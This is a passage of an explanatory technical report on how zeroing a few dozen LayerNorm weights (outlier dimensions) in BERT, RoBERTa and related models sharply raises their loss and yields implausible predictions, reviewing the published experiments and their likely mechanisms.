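# How small weight changes alter the predictions of masked language models

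## What does a masked language model predict, and what counts as a sparse weight edit?

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of them. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of these models, also named BERT. Its training task resembles the cloze exercises in language classes, where students fill in missing words. RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later models of the same type. All three are encoders, which turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers) that engineers can use to classify, tag or search it.

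A masked language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, has about 110 million weights. Most seem expendable, since engineers often delete a large share of a model's weights to save memory, with little loss of accuracy. Yet in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found 48 weights in BERT-base whose removal badly damages the predictions, while removing 48 random weights of the same type has almost no effect. Following one hidden word through the model helps show how so few weights could matter.

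### One hidden word, from text to scores

To hide the last word of the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. The software then replaces "cup" with a special mask symbol.

The model then converts each token into a vector, which in BERT-base has 768 numbers, or coordinates. This starting vector, the embedding, is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. At this stage, the vector at the hidden position encodes only that a mask symbol is there and contains no information about tea or pouring.

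The context arrives in the layers, of which BERT-base has twelve. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is self-attention. The model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and combines them as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write it:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

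Here d is the length of each query and key vector. The product QKᵀ measures how well the query at each position matches the key at every position. The softmax (defined below) turns those matches into shares that add up to one, and the output at each position is the sum of the values multiplied by their shares. BERT-base runs twelve such computations in parallel in every layer. In BERT the sum covers positions to the left and the right, whereas in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, it covers only the positions up to the current one.

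The second sublayer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that reduces it to 768 numbers. Both sublayers have a residual connection, which adds the sublayer's input to its output, so each sublayer adjusts the vector instead of replacing it.

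### LayerNorm

One more operation accompanies each sublayer, and much of the later evidence turns on it. LayerNorm takes a single token's vector x with m coordinates, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and returns for each coordinate j

yⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The learned weights γⱼ and βⱼ are the scaling factor and the bias of coordinate j. Every LayerNorm in the model has its own scaling factors and biases, 768 of each in BERT-base.

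If both γⱼ and βⱼ are zero, the output at coordinate j is zero for every token of every text, so two weights are enough to switch off a coordinate at that point in the model. A change to one coordinate also affects the rest at the next LayerNorm, because the mean and the variance depend on all coordinates. For example, standardising the vector (1, 2, 3, 10) gives roughly (−0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70). Replacing the 10 with 0 gives roughly (−0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34). The first three inputs are the same, but all three of their outputs have moved and two have changed sign. Changing a coordinate with very large values has the greatest effect on the others.

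The position of LayerNorm differs between models. In BERT it comes after each sublayer and its residual addition, an arrangement that Xiong and colleagues call post-LN:

h = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)), then output = LayerNorm(h + FeedForward(h))

For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, moved it to the input of each sublayer, which is the pre-LN arrangement, and added one last LayerNorm after the final layer:

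h = x + Attention(LayerNorm(x)), then output = h + FeedForward(LayerNorm(h))

RoBERTa follows BERT here, as *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) notes. ModernBERT instead uses pre-normalisation without biases, according to *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a paper on Icelandic encoders with the same architecture.

The same edit can have different effects in different models. In BERT, setting one scaling factor and its bias βⱼ to zero in a layer's second LayerNorm makes that coordinate zero in everything the next layer receives. In GPT-2, the edit zeroes the coordinate only in the input to one sublayer, because the residual addition carries the original value past that sublayer. ModernBERT has no βⱼ, so the edit zeroes only the scaling factor.

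### From scores to a prediction

After the twelfth layer, the output head converts the vector at the hidden position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, give BERT's version exactly. With x as the final vector,

x′ = GELU(x W_FC + b_FC)

z = LayerNorm(x′) W_emb + b_last

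p = softmax(z)

W_FC is a learned 768-by-768 matrix, and GELU is a smooth non-linear function. W_emb is the matrix of word embeddings, so each token's score is the dot product of the processed vector and that token's embedding, plus a fixed bias for the token. GPT-2's head has no W_FC step and no b_last. In both heads, changing a single coordinate just before the multiplication by W_emb changes every token's score by an amount that depends on that token's embedding.

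The softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The token with the highest probability is the model's top prediction. The cross-entropy loss measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all graded positions. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to lower this loss on 15 per cent of the tokens in each text, chosen at random. Because the mask symbol does not appear when people later use the model, they replaced only 80 per cent of the chosen tokens with it, replaced 10 per cent with a random token, and left 10 per cent unchanged.

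Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. Kovaleva and colleagues measured a loss of 2.30 for the intact BERT-base on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That is a perplexity of about 10, which a model would also get by splitting its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct. Splitting it equally among all 30,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.3.

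Now suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens compete for the gap after "She poured the tea into a".

| | Score | Probability | Probability if "mug" gains 1 point | Probability if "senate" gains 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup (correct) | 5.0 | 0.615 | 0.375 | 0.307 |
| mug | 4.5 | 0.373 | 0.618 | 0.186 |
| senate | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.506 |
| Loss | | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
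| Perplexity | | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. "Mug" trails "cup" by half a point, and any shift larger than that makes it the top prediction. "Senate" needs a shift of more than four points. Both are wrong, but "mug" fits the sentence, while "senate" is an implausible prediction, meaning one that does not fit in grammar or meaning. The loss is similar for the two errors (0.98 for "mug" and 1.18 for "senate") because it depends only on the probability of "cup". The loss can also rise without a change in the top prediction. If the score of "cup" falls to 4.6, the loss rises to 0.66, but "cup" remains the top prediction.

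### Changing a few weights

Write all the weights of a model as one long list θ with n entries. A weight edit adds a change vector δ of the same length:

θ′ = θ + δ

The edit is sparse if only k entries of δ are nonzero and k is far smaller than n. Nobody has set a threshold, but in the BERT experiments k is a few dozen and n is 110 million.

A weight edit δ can be measured by how many weights it changes and how far it moves them. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) uses the standard measures for both. The L₀ count is the number of non-zero entries in δ, the L₂ norm is its Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single weight. Moving one weight by 10 gives an L₀ of 1 and an L₂ of 10. Moving all 110 million weights of BERT-base by 0.001 each gives almost the same L₂, about 10.5, but an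 L₀ of 110 million. Duan and colleagues, who tested their defence on image classifiers, sort attacks on weights into sparse ones, continuous ones that spread small noise over many weights, and structured ones that alter whole groups together. These categories can overlap. The 48-weight edit to BERT-base is sparse by count and also structured, because it changes the same two coordinates in all twelve layers.

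The change to each chosen weight can take several forms:

- Zeroing sets δᵢ = −θᵢ. The size of the change equals the size of the weight, so zeroing a large weight is a bigger intervention than zeroing a small one.
- Adding noise draws δᵢ at random, on a scale that the experimenter picks.
- Flipping the sign sets δᵢ = −2θᵢ, twice the movement of zeroing.
- Flipping a bit changes one binary digit of the stored number, and the effect depends almost entirely on which digit.

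In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, so a sign flip is a special case of a bit flip. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is too large for any later step to compensate for. Each of these edits changes one weight, so k = 1.

Zero also isn't a neutral value for every weight. LayerNorm's scaling factors normally start training at one and its biases at zero, so setting a scaling factor to zero removes the coordinate's signal rather than returning the factor to its untrained state.

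A random edit picks weights by chance and serves as the control. A targeted edit uses a rule, such as choosing the weights with the largest values, those with the steepest gradients (where the loss is most sensitive), or those at a particular position in the model. The random control also depends on which weights can be drawn. Kovaleva and colleagues drew random coordinates from within LayerNorm and zeroed the scaling factor and bias of each in every layer, following the same layout as their targeted edit. A draw from all 110 million weights in BERT-base would nearly always pick weights from the large matrices instead, because LayerNorm holds only about 0.04 per cent of the total.

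A weight edit changes the model's stored weights, so it affects every text the model processes afterwards. An experimenter can also disturb a model by changing its input or its activations. Changing the input, for instance by swapping a word or adding a typing error, affects only that text and leaves the model as it was. Changing the activations, the vectors that the model computes on the way to an answer, also leaves the stored weights the same. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) did something of this kind in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* when they removed a single activation channel, which this report calls a coordinate. However, a weight edit can have the same effect as a change to the activations. Zeroing a scaling factor and its bias forces one activation to zero at that point for all inputs, so it gives the same outputs as setting that activation to zero directly.

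### The models and their sizes

Masked diffusion language models write whole texts by masked prediction. They start from a sequence made entirely of masks and fill it in over several steps. Their training masks a random share of each text, anywhere from none to all of it. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion weights, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, and Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*.

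The parameter counts below come from Devlin and colleagues for BERT and from *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, for the other two encoders. The ModernBERT paper gives BERT-large 330 million parameters instead of Devlin and colleagues' 340 million, but the difference is too small to matter here.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Coordinates per token | Place of LayerNorm |
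|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 768 | after each sublayer |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 1,024 | after each sublayer |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 12 | 768 | after each sublayer |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | after each sublayer |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | 22 | 768 | before, no biases |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 28 | 1,024 | before, no biases |
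| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 12 | 768 | before each sublayer |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | before each sublayer |
| LLaDA 8B | 8.02 billion | 32 | 4,096 | before (RMSNorm) |

RMSNorm, in the last row, is a simpler relative of LayerNorm that rescales the vector without first subtracting the mean.

The figure of 48 comes from BERT-base's row. The model has twelve layers, and the final LayerNorm in each has one scaling factor and one bias per coordinate. Two coordinates therefore account for 2 × 2 × 12 = 48 weights. Of the model's 110 million weights, that is about one in 2.3 million.

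## How few weights must change before the predictions fail?

In August 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues reported in *BERT Busters* (Findings of ACL-IJCNLP) that zeroing between 8 and 144 weights raised the loss in each of six masked language models. Zeroing 16 weights did modest harm to the smallest model, but zeroing 48 in RoBERTa raised its perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Earlier studies of deleting weights from BERT had mostly shown how many it could lose.

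### Choosing the weights

The selection rule looks for coordinates whose LayerNorm weights are unusual in many layers at once. For the LayerNorm at the end of each layer, Kovaleva and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the scaling factors, and separately those of the biases. A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if it meets two conditions:

- Its scaling factor and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from their means.
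- This happens in at least half of the model's layers.

The second condition excludes most coordinates that would meet the first by chance. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about two of the 768 scaling factors in any layer would lie that far out by chance, but the same coordinate would almost never do so in many layers and on both weights. Two coordinates in BERT-base meet both conditions, numbers 308 and 381 (counting from zero). According to the layer statistics in the paper's appendix, 308 meets the threshold on both weights in eight of the twelve layers, and 381 does so in seven.

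"Outlier" here means far from the average in either direction. In layer 11, the scaling factors average 0.817. Coordinate 308 has the largest, 1.671, and coordinate 381 has one of the smallest, 0.185. Coordinate 381's scaling factor is among the ten smallest in every layer, but its bias in layer 11 is the largest of all 768.

Two models needed a looser rule. For BERT-large, the deepest of the six, a third of the layers was enough instead of half. For RoBERTa, whose scaling factors have a somewhat different distribution, the threshold dropped to two standard deviations. These adjustments leave some room for choice. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, call the original definition "not entirely formal" and add a third condition, that removing the dimension must do at least five times more damage to accuracy on a test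 task. Their version is more precise, but it makes outlier dimensions damaging by definition, so only the original rule, which selects on the weights alone, can be used to test whether extreme weights predict damage.

Two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the software company Hugging Face, have their outlier dimensions at different coordinates, so the architecture alone does not determine the positions. An attacker or experimenter has to inspect the particular copy to find them.

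The experimenters then zeroed both weights of each outlier dimension in every layer, which is 24 weights per dimension in a twelve-layer model. They also zeroed the same coordinates in the input embeddings and in the linear layers, but saw no significant change and did not pursue this further. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (January 2026) still traces BERT's outliers mainly to LayerNorm weights and biases.

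Zeroing coordinates 308 and 381 throughout BERT-base also doesn't change the weights much more than zeroing an average pair. The L₂ distance is about 4.5 for 308 and 381 and about 4.0 for an average pair (both figures follow from the layer statistics). For 381 alone, the distance is about 2.1, less than the 2.8 for an average coordinate.

### The loss in six models

Kovaleva and colleagues measured the loss on WikiText's validation set with 15 per cent of tokens masked. As a control for one outlier dimension, they zeroed each of the other coordinates in turn and averaged the results. As a control for the full set, they zeroed an equal number of random coordinates and averaged over 1,000 draws. The models include a multilingual BERT (mBERT) and two smaller versions of BERT, BERT-medium with eight layers and BERT-small with four.

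| Model | Unedited loss | Worst outlier dimension zeroed | One random coordinate zeroed | All outlier dimensions zeroed | Equal number of random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 (48 weights) | 2.29 | 5.49 (144 weights) | 2.29 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 (24 weights) | 2.31 | 4.53 (48 weights) | 2.31 |
| mBERT | 1.93 | 3.21 (24 weights) | 1.95 | 6.92 (72 weights) | 1.96 |
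| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 (24 weights) | 2.03 | 7.85 (48 weights) | 2.00 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 (16 weights) | 2.01 | 3.21 (32 weights) | 2.04 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 (8 weights) | 2.26 | 2.93 (16 weights) | 2.28 |

The change looks smaller in these losses than in perplexity because the loss is a logarithm. Unedited RoBERTa has a loss of 1.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.3. Zeroing 24 selected weights raises the perplexity to 187, and zeroing 48 raises it to about 2,570. When 48 random weights are zeroed instead, the perplexity is 7.4. In BERT-base, zeroing 48 selected weights raises the perplexity from 10 to 93.

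Even the edited RoBERTa does better than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity in the tens of thousands for the vocabulary sizes that Puccetti and colleagues cite. But this is a low standard, because a model that ignored the sentence and favoured common words such as "the" would also meet it.

In Kovaleva and colleagues' table, removing 24 weights multiplies RoBERTa's loss by 2.6 (from 1.99 to 5.23), and removing 48 multiplies it by 3.9. Their text, however, says that removing only 24 weights increases the loss "by almost a factor of 4", which matches the table's result for 48.

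The number of weights that must change before the predictions fail depends on the model and on which weights are changed together. Zeroing 24 weights in RoBERTa raises the loss by 3.24, about as much as zeroing 144 in BERT-large (3.21), while zeroing eight in BERT-small raises it by only 0.18. In BERT-base, zeroing the weights in dimension 308 alone raises the loss by about 1.0 and zeroing those in dimension 381 alone raises it by 0.14, but zeroing both sets raises it by 2.23, nearly twice the sum.

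The number of edited layers also matters. Zeroing BERT-base's outlier dimensions in only the first layer or only the last barely changed the loss, but the loss rose as the edit covered more layers. The damage therefore depends on removing the same dimensions repeatedly, so that later layers cannot restore them.

### What the edited models predict

A rise in loss could come from many slightly worse guesses or from absurd ones, and the sample outputs contain plenty of absurd ones. For one sample, Kovaleva and colleagues masked six words in a Wikipedia passage about the reception of the film *Ghostbusters* and had RoBERTa fill them in.

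| Masked word | Unedited RoBERTa | 48 random weights zeroed | 48 outlier weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| released | released | released | never |
| 1984 | 1986 | 1986 | a marker for the end of a text |
| acclaim | acclaim | acclaim | a comma |
| received | received | received | known |
| action | action | action | dinner |
| repeatedly | often | particularly | ever |

The unedited model gets four of the six words right. Its other two answers are wrong but plausible. 1986 is a believable year for the film's release, and "often singled out for praise" means nearly the same as the original. The random edit changes one answer, from "often" to "particularly", which also fits.

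After the outlier edit, all six answers are wrong and most are implausible. For example, the model predicts "dinner" for the masked word in the film's blend of comedy, [MASK] and horror. "Known" is wrong but plausible, because the original reads "well received for" and "well known for" is also good English.

The edit also changes predictions at unmasked positions. The output head can score these positions too, and an intact model normally returns the word already there. In the edited RoBERTa, the film's title becomes a bracket and the word "lock", and "deft blend" becomes "acker". The cross-entropy loss covers only the positions chosen for prediction, so it does not measure this damage.

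The edit harms BERT-base's predictions less, in keeping with its lower loss. For "ice is water frozen into a solid state", the unedited model replaces "solid" with "frozen" and the edited one with "yu". In a sentence about ducks splashing on a pond, the edited model replaces "pond" with "windows". Yet some of its answers still work, such as "would" for "could", and it replaces "transparent" with "white", as the unedited model does. The random edit also has some effect, changing the prediction for "solid" from "frozen" to "liquid", which is grammatical but makes the sentence false.

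These few passages only illustrate the kind of failure, because nobody counted how many of the wrong answers across WikiText were implausible. The loss table shows how large the failure is.

### The damage after fine-tuning

Most users fine-tune BERT rather than ask it to fill in blanks. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples of a task such as judging sentiment. Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the same 48 weights still mattered in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, and then zeroed the weights. In a second experiment, they zeroed the weights before fine-tuning.

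The scores below are on a scale of 100. STS-B and CoLA measure correlation with human judgements, and most of the others measure accuracy.

| Task | Unedited score | 308 zeroed after | 381 zeroed after | Both zeroed after | Random pair zeroed after | Both zeroed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
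| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| RTE (implication, small dataset) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

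The two dimensions affect different tasks. Zeroing dimension 308 lowers the score on sentence similarity by 23 points but on grammatical acceptability by only 2, while zeroing 381 hurts grammatical acceptability much more than sentence similarity. On sentiment, zeroing either one alone has little effect, but zeroing both lowers the score by 21 points. On MRPC, unlike on the other tasks, zeroing both does slightly less harm than zeroing 308 alone.

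A small drop in score can also be a complete failure. On RTE, the fine-tuned model loses only 10 points, but that leaves it at 51.7. Always giving the more common answer would score 53, according to the baselines in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020). The model had only a small lead over that baseline, and the drop erased it.

Zeroing the coordinates before fine-tuning avoids most of the damage, apparently because training can compensate for the missing coordinates. The average loss is 1.5 points according to the table, although the paper's text gives 1.1. Individual results are noisy because each comes from one starting point. On RTE, zeroing coordinate 381 before fine-tuning improved the score by 4 points, while zeroing coordinate 308 lowered it by 5.

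Puccetti and colleagues repeated the main experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Zeroing both dimensions in BERT-base reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 and the CoLA score from 56.9 to 15.9, while zeroing random pairs again had almost no effect. The damage varied considerably on some tasks. On STS-B, for example, the edited model's score averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 15.3. In RoBERTa, MNLI accuracy fell from 87.6 to 44.9. Most of that drop came from dimension 588, where zeroing 24 weights was enough to reduce accuracy to 59.4.

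### Beyond the BERT family

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested four models with other training tasks. ELECTRA includes a small masked language model, called the generator, which supplies replacement words for a second network to detect. XLNet predicts tokens in shuffled orders. BART pairs an encoder with a decoder that generates text, and GPT-2 predicts the next token.

Here the experimenters zeroed coordinates one at a time instead of applying the three-standard-deviation rule, then zeroed together the ones that had raised the loss most. This shows that damaging coordinates exist, but not that looking for extreme weights would have found them in advance.

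| Model | Task | Coordinates zeroed | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base generator | masked prediction | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet-base | prediction in shuffled order | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART-base | news summaries | 2, in the encoder | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | next-token prediction | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Loss rises by more than three points in ELECTRA and XLNet, which is similar to or larger than the rise from the 48-weight edit in BERT-base, though both models start from a high loss. BART's unedited perplexity on ordinary text was unusually high, so the experimenters measured its loss on summaries instead, which makes its result harder to compare.

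The edit to GPT-2 was not sparse in the same sense. Because GPT-2 is a pre-LN model, the experimenters instead zeroed weights in the matrix that produces the feed-forward output. Zeroing one coordinate changed about 185,000 weights, or 0.024 per cent of the model's 770 million, and raised the loss by only 0.2. Zeroing six coordinates changed about 1.1 million weights and raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

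Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 withstood the smaller edit because it is a larger model. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because BERT-large has three times as many weights as BERT-base and is damaged almost as much by the loss of one dimension. GPT-2's pre-LN layout probably contributes, because the residual connection preserves the coordinate's earlier value. BERT's outliers may still be related to a phenomenon in GPT-style models, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compares them to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the attention.

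### Why BERT survives far heavier pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights, usually millions at a time. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, removed 30 to 40 per cent of the weights in BERT-base's large matrices without raising its loss. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, removed 70 per cent, and after further training the network reached 63.2 per cent accuracy on masked words, against 63.5 for the full model. Yet the same network can fail when it loses 48 weights.

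How many weights BERT can lose depends partly on which ones are removed. These pruning methods delete the weights closest to zero, which contribute least to the sums in which they appear. Gordon and colleagues pruned six matrices in each layer and the word embeddings, but not LayerNorm. Even a method that ranked all weights together would rarely remove LayerNorm's scaling factors, which average about 0.8 in most layers of BERT-base. When Chen and colleagues instead removed 70 per cent of the weights at random, accuracy after training was only 32.3 per cent.

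Training also repairs some of the damage. Gordon and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 steps during and after pruning, and Chen and colleagues retrained theirs as well. The fair comparison is therefore with the outlier edit made before fine-tuning, which lowered the score by about 1.5 points. But retraining cannot be the full explanation, because Prasanna and colleagues removed about half of the weights outside the embeddings from fine-tuned models, smallest first, and kept at least 90 per cent of the original performance without retraining.

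The arrangement of the deleted weights matters too. Deleting a single weight in a large matrix affects one of hundreds of terms in a sum. Zeroing a scaling factor and its bias removes a whole coordinate for every token, and with it the input to 2,304 weights in the next layer's query, key and value matrices. The damage occurs only if the model relies on that coordinate, since removing a random one affects just as many weights but hardly changes BERT's predictions. Puccetti and colleagues link this reliance to how often tokens occur in the training text.

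Pruning whole attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, also avoids these coordinates. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* reported in 2019 that BERT could lose up to 40 per cent of its heads without noticeable harm.

Beyond that point, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports a sharp drop. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) reduced BERT's encoder from 85 million to 62 million weights by removing heads, and accuracy fell from 96.8 to 90.1 per cent. Removing those 23 million weights lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while zeroing 48 outlier weights lowered BERT-base's score on MNLI by 28 points, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

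Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the size of the LayerNorm weights could explain the damage. When they zeroed the 24 largest scaling factors in BERT-base and the corresponding biases, wherever in the model they occurred, the loss rose from 2.30 to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases and their scaling factors raised it to 3.42. Zeroing the same number of weights at coordinates 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. Large weights therefore matter, but they matter more when they are at the same position throughout the model. Ordinary pruning does not require deleting the same position in every layer, but Kovaleva and colleagues recommend that engineers add a rule to prevent it.

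## Why do the edited models choose implausible words?

Zeroing coordinates 308 and 381 throughout BERT-base removes their contribution to the output scores and to the next layer's attention scores, and makes every other coordinate grow at the next LayerNorm. These effects follow directly from the model's formulas. Experiments suggest that most of the damage builds up inside the layers, not at the output. Researchers are less sure why training made BERT depend on so few coordinates, but they have linked these coordinates to word position, word frequency, and attention heads that learn to leave a token unchanged.

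### From a missing coordinate to wrong scores

The output head multiplies the final vector by the matrix W_FC, so setting one coordinate to zero removes its contribution and shifts the scores of all 30,000 tokens. Editing only the twelfth layer isolates this effect because no later layer follows. Kovaleva and colleagues found that such an edit barely changes the loss. One likely reason is that the intact model already shrinks coordinate 308 there, as its scaling factor drops from the largest of all 768 in layer 11 to the smallest, 0.273, in layer 12. The direct effect on the scores therefore explains little of the damage in BERT-base.

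The effect on attention takes a little algebra. The key at position b is a weighted sum of the rows of the key matrix, with the coordinates of the token's vector as the weights. If Kⱼ is row j of that matrix and q is the query at some position, then coordinate j adds

xⱼ · (q · Kⱼ) / √d

to the score between q and the key at b, where xⱼ is the coordinate's value at b. Zeroing the coordinate removes this term. If xⱼ were the same at every position, all of the query's scores would move by the same amount and the softmax would cancel the change. The loss matters when xⱼ is much larger at some tokens than at others. The query loses a term too, and there even a constant coordinate counts, because it gives every query the same fixed preference for certain keys.

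Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has 128 tokens and the outlier raises the attention score of the separator, the symbol that ends a sentence, 6 points above the rest. The separator then receives 76 per cent of the attention. Without that lead it receives 0.8 per cent, and the other 127 tokens share the remaining 99.2 per cent. Removing the lead therefore changes the head's output from roughly the separator's value vector to an average of the value vectors across the whole text.

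Puccetti and colleagues saw a change of this kind in BERT-base when they compared the tenth layer's attention maps for a single pair of sentences before and after zeroing the outliers. The intact model's maps have vertical stripes, which appear when nearly every token attends to the same few tokens. These stripes vanish after the edit. Over 1,500 WikiText sequences, they also found that tokens with large values at coordinates 308 or 381 tend to receive more attention from other tokens in the intact model. Random coordinates show no such relation.

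The effect on LayerNorm is the easiest to put into numbers. Take a toy vector with 767 coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, plus one outlier of 20:

with the outlier: σ ≈ √((767 + 20²) / 768) ≈ 1.23

with the outlier set to zero: σ ≈ √(767 / 768) ≈ 1.00

LayerNorm divides by σ, so removing the outlier lowers σ and makes every other coordinate about 23 per cent larger. This effect depends heavily on the outlier's size because its value is squared when computing σ. Removing an outlier of 5 would enlarge the other coordinates by less than 2 per cent, while removing one of 50 would more than double them.

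If every part of the sum grew by 23 per cent, the next LayerNorm would undo the change. But the learned biases do not grow, and the feed-forward network is not linear, so its output does not grow by 23 per cent when its input does. The relative sizes of the parts therefore change, and LayerNorm cannot restore them.

This rescaling follows from the formula, but it may not cause most of the damage. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, zeroed the LayerNorm weights of one coordinate in one layer at a time, in the last four layers of BERT and three other models. They measured how far the predicted probabilities moved and compared this with each coordinate's share of cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and is dominated by coordinates with very large values. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed without the most dominant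 coordinate explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the original similarities. Yet the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. If rescaling caused most of the damage, zeroing the largest coordinates should have changed the predictions most.

### Twelve layers of the same edit

It would be tempting to multiply 1.23 by itself twelve times and conclude that the vectors end up twelve times too large. That doesn't happen, because each LayerNorm resets the scale. What can accumulate is the difference between the edited model's vectors and the intact model's. Let e be that difference as a share of the vector's length. Each layer passes on the inherited difference multiplied by some factor a, and the edit adds a new difference c:

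e after the layer = a · e before it + c

After twelve layers, e = c · (1 + a + a² + … + a¹¹). If we set c at 2 per cent for illustration, e depends heavily on a.

| Factor a | Edit in the first layer only | Edit in all twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (layers repair errors) | 0.001% | 4% |
| 1 (layers preserve errors) | 2% | 24% |
| 1.2 (layers amplify errors) | 15% | 79% |

Kovaleva and colleagues measured the loss, not the vectors, so the real values of a and c are unknown. Their results resemble the first two rows more than the third. Editing only the first layer did little, and zeroing eight weights in the last two layers raised the loss by 0.37, compared with 2.23 for zeroing all 48. Apparently, an error from an earlier layer doesn't grow much by itself, and the damage comes from adding a new one in every layer.

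Some layers are more sensitive than others. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed a coordinate's weights in one layer at a time, the harm was greatest in layers 4 to 6 for coordinate 381 and in layers 10 and 11 for coordinate 308. In Kovaleva and colleagues' heatmap of one random passage, coordinate 381 has visibly large values only in layers 7 to 10. If that passage is typical, rescaling cannot explain the harm in layers 4 to 6, and the coordinate must matter there because of what it feeds into attention and the feed-forward network.

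Another comparison points to the layers in between. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, zeroed RoBERTa's outliers, coordinates 77 and 588, in the token vectors after the model had computed them. A simple classifier trained on those vectors classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.7 per cent accuracy, against 88.4 without the zeroing. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the same two coordinates in every layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and accuracy on the same task fell from 95.0 to 68.8 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Luo and colleagues trained their classifier after the zeroing, so it could adapt. Still, the model needs the two coordinates while it computes everything else, even though the task seems to need little of what they contain.

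### Position in the text

To find the origin of the large values, Luo and colleagues ran 20,000 sentences through BERT-base. Coordinate 557 had the lowest of the 768 values in 96.6 per cent of 3.68 million token vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88 per cent of them.

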